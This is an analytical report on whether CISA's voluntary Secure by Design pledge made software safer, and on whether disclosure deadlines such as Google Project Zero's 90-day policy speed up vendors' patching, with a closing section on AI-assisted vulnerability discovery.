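The agency may have had more success in private. From July 2024 it held monthly technical sessions, each on one of the goals, where about two companies presented their work to around 150 people. Participants could speak candidly because the rules kept their remarks anonymous. Cable said that companies found the sessions valuable and that a new norm was emerging from the discussions on CVE records. Some cloud providers, including Microsoft, had begun to publish records for flaws that they fixed themselves, which the pledge didn't require. Companies could have learned from each other in these sessions, but the evidence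 that they did is mostly the word of Cable, who ran them, and the anonymity rules make it hard for anyone else to check.

### What happened to the program

The program depended heavily on three senior advisers. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration in January 2025. That spring, weeks before the launch signers' reports were due, the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, announced that they were taking the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer. Neither gave a reason, according to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*.

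This makes the low count of June 2025 harder to interpret. Vendors may not have reported because the pledge was weak from the start, or because the people who used to ask them for reports had left. Cable's figure of about 15 reports at six months dates from when the program still had its leaders, but it doesn't settle the matter because no report was due yet. In either case, a pledge whose only penalty is embarrassment needs someone to track who reports, and CISA had not assigned that job to anyone outside the agency before its own staff left.

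The political climate had changed too. In March 2025 BSA, a trade group for large software companies, asked the White House to "end the use of quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", although it didn't name Secure by Design. One person close to the program told Cybersecurity Dive that companies would "clap back" if CISA promoted the pledge again, and that the agency might renew the pledge with so few resources that it would effectively end. Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles.

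CISA as a whole lost about a third of its workforce from the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president proposed cutting as much as $707 million more in his next budget. CyberScoop reported that the agency had shut entire divisions. Its leaders disputed that this was a problem, and Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. That October, CISA published a four-year strategy while it was "still recovering from major workforce cuts", according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

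As of January 2026, CISA had not formally ended the pledge, and its website still invited companies to join by email. In 2024 the pledge's organizers had planned to require signers, in the second year, to eliminate some of the "bad practices" listed in a new government publication, but the January 2026 text still had the original seven goals.

On November 9, 2026, Zabierek and Lord launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) describes its aims as measuring the state of software security, changing the market forces and policies that shape it, and raising the public's expectations of software makers. Zabierek and Lord were still seeking donations and partners to help with the measuring.

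The institute could provide some of the outside scrutiny that Cable wanted, though two years late. But its founders did not announce any plan to assess the pledge's signers, and because they once led the program, they would hardly be neutral judges of whether it worked.

They seem to have moved toward firmer demands. With Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, they responded to a NIST request for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database, a government catalog built on CVE records. They argued that the core problem was a lack of accountability for the quality of records when they are first created, and recommended four structural changes to make software makers responsible for it. The pledge had relied on its signers' good faith to fill in those records properly.

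## Did signers' products become more secure?

Several large signers made their products safer in the year after they signed, mostly by requiring multi-factor authentication where it had been optional. But the companies had begun or announced many of the best-documented changes before the pledge existed, and attackers continued to exploit signers' products.

Officials made larger claims. Six months in, Cable told The Record that the pledge had "exceeded expectations" and that CISA was seeing "significant impacts across the internet ecosystem". Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, opened a December 2024 hearing by arguing that the initiative "has worked because it has been voluntary". The only measure of success he gave in his opening statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), was the number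 of signers. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the hearing to explore the limits of a program with no enforcement mechanism.

### What the best-documented signers changed

Five signers described their progress to The Record in late 2024. The table sets what they changed against what they already had.

| Signer | Change after signing | Figure it gave | Before signing |
|---|---|---|---|
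| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Required multi-factor authentication for administrator accounts from July 2024 | Nearly 700,000 customers enrolled for the first time since April 2024 | "Well aligned" with the pledge, by its own account |
| Fortinet | Turned on automatic updates for entry-level devices; required multi-factor authentication for its cloud services | None | No default passwords; CWE labels on its records; a disclosure policy |
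| Microsoft | Required multi-factor authentication for several cloud administration sites from October 2024 | None for these sites | Multi-factor authentication on by default for new customers; CWE labels |
| Okta | Logged more security events, with more detail | 91% of administrators use multi-factor authentication; target 100% | Earlier rate not given |
| Sophos | Planned new login methods, more logging and scheduled firmware updates, mostly for 2025 | None | Multi-factor authentication mandatory for all users |

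AWS gave the largest number, but it is hard to interpret. The count starts in April, before the pledge opened on May 8, and AWS didn't say how many customers had yet to enroll. Some of the new customers a cloud company gains each year would also turn on multi-factor authentication without a pledge. The July requirement is better evidence of change, because it no longer left the choice to customers.

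Fortinet's automatic updates are more likely to be an effect of the pledge. They address one of the seven goals, and Fortinet didn't list them among what it had done before signing. Its security chief, Carl Windsor, said the change had "measurably increased" the rate at which customers installed patches, but The Record didn't report a measurement. Fortinet also urged customers with old, unsupported devices to move to newer ones or to cloud versions that it could patch itself. Such moves make customers safer and sell more Fortinet products, so the company had a reason to encourage them even without the pledge.

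Okta came closest to describing a change caused by the pledge itself. David Bradbury, its chief security officer, said that "in the process of making this commitment" the company had found exceptions to some of its default settings and planned to close them. We would expect this if a public promise makes managers look harder at their own products. But this is one executive's account, and the gap was modest, since nine in ten administrators already used multi-factor authentication.

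Google and Cloudflare are harder to assess. Bugcrowd credited Google with aligning its internal programs with the pledge's principles, but Google's best-known success, the near-absence of memory errors in Android's new code, predates the pledge. A Google spokesperson also told The Record that the company didn't agree with "every detail" of the pledge. CISA's progress page linked to Cloudflare's posts on account security, audit logs, classes of vulnerability and faster delivery of new kernels (the cores of operating systems). Cloudflare reported on more of the pledge than most signers did, but its posts don't establish what prompted the changes they describe.

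### Microsoft had stronger reasons to change

Microsoft was under heavy pressure from sources other than the pledge. A group called Storm-0558 attacked the company in mid-2023, and in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an attack by another group, Midnight Blizzard. That spring the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyberattacks, criticized Microsoft over the first attack.

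Microsoft's main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, is older than both the board's report and the pledge. In an internal email that Microsoft (2023) published that November, security chief Charlie Bell promised wider use of multi-factor authentication by default, standard login code across the company's products, and a 50% cut in the time taken to fix cloud vulnerabilities.

Bell expanded the program on May 3, 2024, five days before CISA launched the pledge. In Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024), he cited the review board's findings and the Midnight Blizzard attack. He matched the new goals to all four of the board's recommendations for Microsoft and all 12 for cloud providers, and tied part of senior executives' pay to progress. He didn't mention the pledge. Computer Weekly also credited the board with prompting the expansion.

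For at least five of the pledge's seven goals, Microsoft had already started the relevant work or announced it.

| Pledge goal | What Microsoft reported | Earlier sign of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Mandatory for several administration sites, October 2024 | Default for new customers by November 2023, with wider defaults to follow |
| Classes of vulnerability | One standard login library in all its applications | Planned in November 2023 |
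| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Coordinated disclosure | Adopted more than a decade earlier |
| CVE records | CWE labels on every record; records for critical cloud flaws from June 2024 | Labels in use by early May 2024, when Microsoft also promised them for serious cloud flaws |
| Evidence of intrusions | More log data for customers | A list of actions from October 2023 |

These dates don't entirely rule out an effect of the pledge. CISA had negotiated the text with the industry, so Microsoft may have known what the pledge would ask for when it wrote its May 3 plan. In that plan, Microsoft promised CWE labels and CPE entries for serious cloud flaws, the same two fields that CISA asked for five days later. Companies sometimes start complying with a measure before it takes effect, and a simple before-and-after comparison would miss that. But the review board had also made recommendations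 about transparency, and Microsoft cited only the board and the attacks in its explanation.

When Microsoft did mention the pledge, it presented it as support for an existing effort. Its September progress report, *Securing our future* (2024), describes the pledge as "reinforcing" the company's dedication to security. The following spring, Microsoft published a separate account of its work on the pledge's goals, titled "One year of success". That account covered the previous 18 months, including roughly the first six months of the Secure Future Initiative, before the pledge existed.

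The one-year account does include some useful figures. Almost half of the users who contribute code on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, had turned on multi-factor authentication. A new way of patching Windows 11 without a restart cut required restarts from 12 a year to four and cut the time organizations took to adopt updates by 60%. Neither the 2023 email nor the May 2024 plan mentions this patching method, so it is one of the few changes that the earlier plans can't explain. But Microsoft gave no new figure for the share of its enterprise customers using multi-factor authentication, which Easterly had put at about a quarter in early 2023. An updated figure would have been the most direct measure of progress on the pledge's first goal.

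Other Microsoft figures measure effort or internal security. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the program had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. CIO Dive reported that 92% of employees' productivity accounts used phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and that Microsoft was fixing 73% of cloud vulnerabilities within its new, shorter time limit. Microsoft had nearly completed five of the program's 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11 more. An outside observer quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* saw "smart and substantive initial progress", but his examples were mostly about organization, such as hiring, performance reviews and who reports to the board.

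The attacks and the review board explain most of what Microsoft did better than the pledge does, because a promise with no penalty is unlikely to have moved that many engineers. The pledge may have affected when Microsoft made some changes, and it probably affected what the company published.

### Snowflake changed after its customers lost data

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyze large amounts of data. In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts that had no multi-factor authentication, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in Snowflake's code.

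CISA's progress page links to two Snowflake announcements. In one, the company said that by November 2025 it would block logins that use only a password. In the other, it said it would automatically disable customers' passwords found in leaks on the dark web.

Blocking password-only logins would fulfill the pledge's first goal, and it would also stop the attack that Snowflake's customers had just suffered. The pledge covers default passwords but not leaked ones, and Snowflake's customers had just lost data through leaked passwords. The breaches are therefore the likelier cause of the leaked-password measure, and they may well explain the login rule too.

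The rest of the industry was moving in the same direction. AWS, Microsoft and Fortinet made multi-factor authentication mandatory for some users within months of each other, though attackers had not broken into their customers' accounts in the same way. Snowflake might eventually have followed them even without a breach or a pledge. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need Snowflake's internal plans from before the attacks, or a group of similar data companies that signed the pledge but had no breach.

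The timetable was also slow for a company in that position. November 2025 was 18 months after the pledge opened, and until the change reached a customer, a stolen password could still be enough to get into that customer's account. Announcing a date is weaker evidence of improved security than meeting it.

### PowerSchool's pledge did not cover the way in

PowerSchool, which makes student-records software for schools, was one of six companies that joined an earlier CISA pledge for education software in 2023. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen login to PowerSchool's customer-support portal to access schools' data.

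The school pledge was in some ways stricter than the one that followed. It set a deadline of three or six months for each promise, according to the text reproduced in THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors*. Within three months, a signer had to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, put complete details and a CWE label on every new CVE record, and name a senior business leader responsible for security. Within six, it had to publish security statistics and a "roadmap" for safer development, and offer customers free security logs and free single sign-on, which lets people reach several services through one account that their school controls. All the deadlines had passed well before the breach.

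The signers promised very little on multi-factor authentication. The roadmap had to outline how the company "plans to nudge all users, including students" toward using it, and the published statistics "may" include how many customers and administrators used it. CISA was realistic about users, since many students don't have a phone to receive a login code. But the pledge also didn't require a second factor for vendors' own support staff, who don't have that problem.

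| Promised control | Where it applied | Would it have stopped a stolen support login? |
|---|---|---|
| Free single sign-on | Schools' own logins to the product | No |
| Free security logs | Schools' records of activity | No, though logs can help a school trace an intrusion |
| Plan to nudge users toward multi-factor authentication | Users of the product | Only if the company had gone further and required it for support accounts |
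| Disclosure policy and CVE records | Flaws in the software | No, because the intruder had a working login |

A missing second factor on the support portal would therefore have been a serious security failure but not a broken promise. The breach shows that precise deadlines are not enough if the promises cover the product and the intruder comes in through the vendor's own systems. The 2024 pledge had the same limitation, since its multi-factor authentication goal was about customers. The breach doesn't show whether PowerSchool kept its other commitments, such as publishing the roadmap or giving schools free logs.

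### Attackers kept exploiting signers' products

CISA adds a flaw to its public Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog once it has evidence that attackers are using it. In July 2025 it added a flaw in Chromium, the code on which Google's Chrome browser is built (CISA, 2025). The program failed to check data it received before acting on it, an error called improper input validation.

In a worse case that October, attackers exploited a flaw in the Windows service that companies use to distribute updates to their own machines, and Microsoft had to release an emergency patch because an earlier one "did not fully mitigate" the problem, according to a CISA alert reprinted in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

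The security company Cyble counted 39 Microsoft flaws among the catalog's additions in 2025, up from 36 in 2024. Ten other vendors or projects had at least five each, and five of those ten belonged to signers: Cisco, Fortinet, Google's Chromium, Ivanti and Citrix. But counts fell from 2024 to 2025 for both Ivanti and Adobe, which was not on CISA's list of signers in September 2025. The counts therefore show no clear difference between signers and non-signers.

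A signer hasn't necessarily broken the pledge if attackers exploit its product. Signers promised only a good-faith effort, and each chose which classes of vulnerability to reduce. If a company promised fewer SQL injection flaws, a memory error in another product isn't evidence of whether it succeeded.

Much of the vulnerable code is also older than the pledge. SecurityWeek reported that 94 of the 245 flaws CISA added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 (38%) had become public in 2024 or earlier. The oldest was a Microsoft Office flaw from 2007. Even a newly discovered flaw may be in code the vendor wrote years ago. And attackers favor products with many users, so a large signer can appear on the list more often than a small, careless company that they ignore.

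Likewise, a signer with no new entries in the catalog for a year may have improved its security or may have been lucky.

### The industry's old flaws persist

In August 2026 CISA published its *Vulnerability Review* for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025). According to *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026), the review's central finding is that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities belong to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses". These are types of coding error that have appeared on MITRE's annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of the ten most common types today would have met MITRE's 2007 definition of "unforgivable", a well-documented, obvious mistake that is trivial to exploit.

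*CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) conflates these two findings by applying the "unforgivable" label to the whole 41.5%, which makes the result sound worse than it is. It also reports a modest improvement among customers, with operators of critical infrastructure patching exploited flaws faster than before, though still not within CISA's recommended times.

Most break-ins in the period came from criminals scanning the internet for known flaws, rather than from governments using secret ones. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) lists the six weaknesses that CISA identified as the main causes. They include SQL injection, the error behind the MOVEit thefts, and functions that perform a critical operation without requiring a login.

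The most recent rankings don't suggest a turning point either. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, which ranks weaknesses among exploited flaws, command injection rose from third place to first and missing authentication from seventh to fourth. Command injection resembles SQL injection, but the attacker's text reaches the operating system instead of a database. CISA added 187 exploited flaws to its catalog in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, an increase of about a third in the pledge's first full calendar year.

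CISA blamed the persistence of these weaknesses on company culture and a failure to adopt secure-by-design practices. That is a fair reading of the industry, but the figures can't show whether the pledge worked, because they combine signers with non-signers and cover a period that began seven months before the pledge.

The 41.5% looks even less informative given the age of the catalog's entries. Gale reports 1,185 entries in fiscal 2024 and 1,422 in fiscal 2025. If those are year-end totals, five in every six entries were already there by September 2024, when the pledge was less than five months old. Even if signers had stopped producing stubborn weaknesses on the day they signed, the share would barely have moved. The share would also rise, despite the improvement, if vendors eliminated newer kinds of flaw and left the old ones alone.

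The catalog is an incomplete count of attacks. Gale, whose employer sells a tool for detecting attacks that such lists miss, notes that the security firm VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, more than three times as many as CISA added. Some of the growth in CISA's list may therefore reflect how many cases the agency managed to confirm. CISA described the review as a baseline from before AI-assisted discovery of flaws became widespread, and that change will make later comparisons even harder.

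### A test that public data would allow

A more direct test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign. The CVE goal is the best place to start, because anyone can check the public records for the CWE labels and CPE entries (standard product names) that signers pledged to include.

Researchers would first match each signer with non-signers of similar size that sell similar products, for example Microsoft and IBM with Oracle and SAP. Saved copies of CISA's list from different months would show roughly when each signer joined.

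The evaluator would then calculate the share of each vendor's new records that had both fields when the vendor first published them. NIST has long added missing details to records in its National Vulnerability Database, so a record that looks complete today may have been nearly empty when the vendor released it. Zabierek, Lord and Leiserson likewise wanted software makers to be responsible for a record's quality when it is created.

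The data should go back at least two years before May 2024, to show whether signers were already improving faster than other vendors. Microsoft, for example, began publishing CWE labels in early 2024, before the pledge, so comparing 2023 with 2025 would make that change look like an effect of the pledge. Fortinet, by contrast, already supplied the labels and had little room to improve on this measure.

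As with the untargeted chemicals in 33/50, it would also help to track something the pledge left out, such as whether vendors gave each flaw a severity score. If signers improved just as much on severity scores as on CWE labels, the likely cause would be a general effort to write better records.

Checking whether the labels are accurate takes more work, but NIST does some of it by comparing the CWE labels each publisher assigns with those NIST's analysts choose, then grading the publisher on the match. In NIST's *CWE Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) U.S. Civilian Government* (2025), CISA's own labels matched in 19 of 22 cases (86.4%), which put the agency in the middle of three grades. The same scores for vendors would let an evaluator test whether signers' labels are accurate, as they pledged.

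NIST fell behind on adding details to vulnerability records at about the time the pledge began. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that the agency had struggled to keep up since early 2024, and that in April 2026 it began adding details only to the highest-risk vulnerabilities. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. An evaluator who used NIST's scores would have to end the comparison before April 2026 or limit all of it to the highest-risk vulnerabilities. For the backlog years, it would be safer to have experts label a random sample of records without knowing which vendors had signed.

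Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable name for the affected software. A CPE entry is such a name and is half of what CISA asked for, so the industry seems to be getting worse at providing that half. However, Alrich has a reason to stress the problem because his group promotes a different kind of identifier. Non-signers could also account for all of the decline.

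Better records would not prove that the products were safer. They could even make a vendor look worse by adding flaws to MITRE's rankings, which leave out some exploited flaws whose descriptions are too thin to identify the error. To test whether products became safer, an evaluator could count only exploited flaws in code that first shipped after the vendor signed, using the affected versions that many CVE records list. Few such flaws would have become known in the pledge's first year, so a fair test would need several years of data.

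## Do disclosure deadlines make vendors fix flaws faster?

Disclosure deadlines probably make vendors fix flaws faster, though nobody has tested this with an experiment. In the best-known study, publishing a flaw more than doubled the rate at which vendors released patches. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in widely used software and normally publishes unfixed ones after 90 days. It says vendors have fixed about 95% of its findings in time. But publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so a badly chosen deadline can leave customers worse off.

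### How a finder sets a deadline

Coordinated disclosure usually has four steps:

1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, often with a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, and the finder proposes or announces a date for publication.
3. The vendor writes a patch, tests it and releases it to customers.
4. The finder publishes the technical details.

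With a disclosure deadline, the finder publishes the flaw on the announced date even if the vendor hasn't patched it. Customers then learn that they are exposed and that the vendor knew, and the vendor has to rush out a patch while attackers study the flaw. The finder can do this without a law or any promise from the vendor.

*A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, 2020) reproduces one finder's log of a report to the software maker CyberLink. The finder contacted CyberLink on October 11, 2011, and the company asked for the proof of concept the same day. It updated the product on November 9, but the attack still worked. After hearing nothing more for a month, the finder published the attack.

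### From silence to 90 days

Some people in the industry long favored keeping flaws secret because they thought publishing them would only help attackers. But secrecy gave vendors little reason to hurry. Many fixed flaws slowly, and some ignored or threatened to sue the people who reported them. Frustrated finders turned to *full disclosure*, publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, because they thought the public had a right to know.

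The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws from the people who find them to vendors. In 2000, it adopted a compromise under which it would, by default, publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available.

Ruohonen and colleagues read 4,867 entries in a public database of exploits, most of them from the late 2000s and early 2010s, and found that finders still complained of vendors who wouldn't cooperate. These are the finders' own accounts, and a database of published exploits may overrepresent disputes. Still, the complaints suggest that approaching vendors privately often failed when the finder set no deadline.

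Google's researchers also let vendors decide when flaws were made public, and did so for more than a decade, according to a policy document from Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025). Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, gave vendors 90 days instead.

### What the patching data show

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested how publicly disclosing a flaw affects patching in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to see when each flaw became public and when the vendor patched it. Vendors were "137% more likely to patch due to disclosure", and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

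The 137% refers to the patching rate, which is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't done so already. The researchers estimated this rate with a survival model, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here a flaw "survives" until the vendor patches it. The model can also use flaws that still had no patch when the study ended, which a simple average of patching times would have to leave out.

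Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, and publication raises that rate by 137%, to 2.37%. The average wait falls from 100 days to about 42, and the chance of a patch within 30 days rises from 26% to 51%. Either way, almost every flaw has a patch within a year. The 137% is therefore an increase in the speed of patching, not in the number of flaws that eventually get patched. If the rate were constant, as in this example, a 29-day reduction would mean that the average wait fell from about 50 days to 21.

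*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), the journal version, reports that the instantaneous probability of a patch rises "by nearly two and a half times". This appears to be the same effect as the other version's 137% increase, since a rate that is 137% higher is 2.37 times the original. The journal version also reports consistent results from a second public dataset.

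Both versions found that vendors patched severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and that open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, patched faster than companies with closed code. Vendors also patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had handled them. The researchers suggested that CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and that vendors found its analysis useful. Its 45-day deadline may also have helped.

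The study measures what vendors did after publication, but a deadline also works by threatening publication. A vendor that patches on day 40 to avoid publication on day 45 looks in the data like one that patched without any disclosure, so the study could understate the effect of deadlines. It could also overstate the effect of publication if finders who know that a patch is nearly ready publish just before it appears.

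A later reanalysis, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), is much less encouraging. It used data the researchers had released, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately disclosed ones. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised model.

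That conclusion seems to have the sign backward. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a higher patching rate and so a shorter wait. The post's output has positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source projects, and Arora and colleagues found that both were patched faster. The coefficient for private disclosure is also positive, so if the post describes that variable correctly, the 35% means that vendors patched privately disclosed flaws faster on average.

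The result is also unstable. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that the patching rate for private reports was nearly three times the rate for public ones in 2001, but about 30% lower in 2003. According to the post, the model's fit is "very poor". The result is too weak to overturn the original study or to confirm it. The evidence that disclosure speeds up patching therefore comes mainly from one research team's work with data more than 20 years old.

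### Why publication costs a vendor money

If investors expect a flaw to cost a vendor sales, its share price should fall when the flaw becomes public. In *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) tested for such a fall using 146 announcements about 18 companies between January 1999 and May 2004. For each announcement, they estimated from the previous months' trading how the company's shares normally moved with the Nasdaq index, then measured how far the share price differed from that estimate on the day of the announcement.

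Shares fell by about 0.6% more than expected on the day of the announcement. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, which would pay for a lot of patching. The fall was statistically significant on that day, but not over any longer period. The estimated loss over that day and the next ten was 0.8%, but prices vary so much over that time that it could easily be chance. Investors may have overreacted and then corrected themselves, or the loss may have lasted but been too small to detect.

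The announcements came from news reports and CERT advisories, so the sample leaves out the many flaws that attracted little attention. Vendors had a patch ready in only 24% of cases. The study shows that bad security news can hurt a vendor, at least briefly, even though its contracts usually protect it from lawsuits.

Vendors can also put pressure on each other. Many products contain the same borrowed code, so one flaw can affect several companies. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors and found that patching times depended on how many direct rivals and how many companies in other markets shared the flaw.

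The effect of companies in other markets is more interesting because they can't take the vendor's customers. One explanation is that the first company to patch reveals the flaw to everyone, including attackers, which creates a deadline for the others.

### Project Zero's record

Project Zero's current policy is called "90+30". If the vendor releases a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that customers have time to install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details on day 90. A vendor that expects to finish within two more weeks can ask for a 14-day extension. Vendors get only seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

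By July 29, 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. It therefore reports 95.5% as fixed under deadline, counting fixes that arrived during the extension. Google also granted longer exceptions in ten cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws.

The table compares newer reports from *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public log, with the record since extensions began. The 2026 row covers only flaws whose 90 days had run out by the log's November 3, 2026 update.

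| Flaws | Total | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the next 14 days | Not fixed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Reported in 2026 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The 2026 figures look worse mainly because of Google's own Android and Pixel products, which had five of the six unfixed flaws. Two of those five had been open for 231 days, since March 17. The sixth flaw was Samsung's and was only two days past its deadline. Vendors other than Google had fixed 35 of their 36 flaws by day 104, which is about as good as the long-run record.

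Google was also slow the year before. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists three flaws in BigWave, a component of Pixel phones, that took about 200 days to fix. Project Zero gave Google the same deadline as other vendors, but this evidently didn't make Google's product teams hurry.

Some vendors seem to time their fixes to the deadline. In October 2025, Microsoft fixed two Windows flaws 103 days after they were reported, one day before the longest standard extension would have ended. In 2026 it fixed two others in 8 and 19 days, so it can move much faster when it chooses to or when the flaw is simple.

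These figures don't show how many flaws vendors would have fixed within 90 days without a deadline. Project Zero's best evidence is that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But as with the signers of the CISA pledge, other things changed in those years, and the team offers no comparison group.

Another risk is that deadlines only change which flaws vendors fix first. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports without deadlines. If a vendor takes engineers off one flaw to fix another, Project Zero's numbers improve, but customers may be no safer. The team expects vendors to hire more staff and set better priorities as more finders use deadlines.

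In July 2025 Project Zero changed its policy because many fixes were not reaching users. Announcing the change, Willis (2025) described an "upstream patch gap". A chipmaker, for example, may fix a flaw in its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker builds that fix into an update. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publicly names the vendor and product and gives the date the deadline expires. It withholds the technical details to avoid helping attackers.

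The new logs have a column for the first known date on which a user's device received the fix. For one Samsung flaw in 2025, that date was three weeks after the official fix. Most entries in both logs list the date as "Unknown", so even Project Zero's fix times often measure when a vendor finished the fix rather than when users received it.

### What is the best deadline?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a policymaker acting for society would choose a deadline. A vendor left alone patches too late, because it pays for the whole patch but suffers only part of the harm to its customers. A deadline gives the vendor more reason to patch sooner. But if the deadline comes too early, the flaw becomes public while customers have no defense.

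In a simplified example with invented numbers, a patch costs the vendor $300,000 if it takes 120 days, $600,000 if it takes 60 and $1.2 million if it takes 30. Attacks on the unpatched flaw cost customers $10,000 a day while it is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public. The vendor loses a quarter as much in sales and reputation, and chooses the patch date that minimizes its total cost.

| Deadline | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total cost |
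|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $400,000 | $900,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | $600,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,100,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | $600,000 | $2,400,000 | $3,000,000 |

In this example, the best deadline is the earliest one that the vendor will meet. Shortening it from 60 days to 30 doesn't produce a faster patch, because the extra speed would cost the vendor more than it saves, so customers are left exposed to a public flaw for 30 days. Immediate publication is the worst policy in the table, even though it produces a patch twice as fast as silence does, much as Arora and colleagues found in real data.

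Project Zero disputes that publication greatly increases the danger. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a modern device, and the team typically publishes only one of them. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in, so publishing a few unfixed flaws has a "neutral short-term effect" on attackers. The argument is reasonable for the kind of flaw the team studies, but an attacker may need only a simple SQL injection flaw like the one in MOVEit.

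A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what the vendor fixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found signs of this in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* Attacks spiked after a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

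They also found that attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly, the opposite of what opponents of disclosure would expect. Customers may have taken precautions once they knew about the flaw, though the study couldn't randomize which flaws were published. The simple model leaves all of this out because it assumes every customer is safe on the day the patch appears. Project Zero's policy includes an extra 30 days because customers are slow to install patches.

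### When AI finds the flaws

These policies were based on the assumption that finding a serious flaw took rare skill, which would keep the number of reports manageable for vendors. That stopped being true in 2026. Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he spent six hours using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. Flaws found by AI also tend to be serious. Kovacs (2026) reports that Google's analysis found them more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

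AI gives reasons for both shorter and longer deadlines. If a finder can discover a flaw in six hours with free tools, so can a criminal. A secret flaw therefore becomes more dangerous each day, which favors shorter deadlines. But AI may also make it easier to turn a published report into a working attack, which would weaken Project Zero's case that publication does little harm.

But a vendor with hundreds of reports can't fix each one as quickly as before. Suppose the extra reports double the cost of every patch in the worked example, because the vendor's engineers are already busy. The vendor would then patch on about day 85, and a 60-day deadline that used to work perfectly would leave customers exposed to a public flaw for about 25 days. AI tools that write patches could lower the cost, and some vendors already use them to propose fixes.

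Open-source projects have the least room to adjust because volunteers maintain many of them. A deadline can make a reluctant company spend more on security, but it doesn't give unpaid volunteers more time. Volunteers told Cybersecurity Dive that a "tidal wave" of AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them, and they couldn't ignore them all because some were startlingly accurate. Well-run projects can still fix flaws very quickly. In Project Zero's 2026 log, the volunteers behind the font software FreeType fixed four flaws in four days or less.

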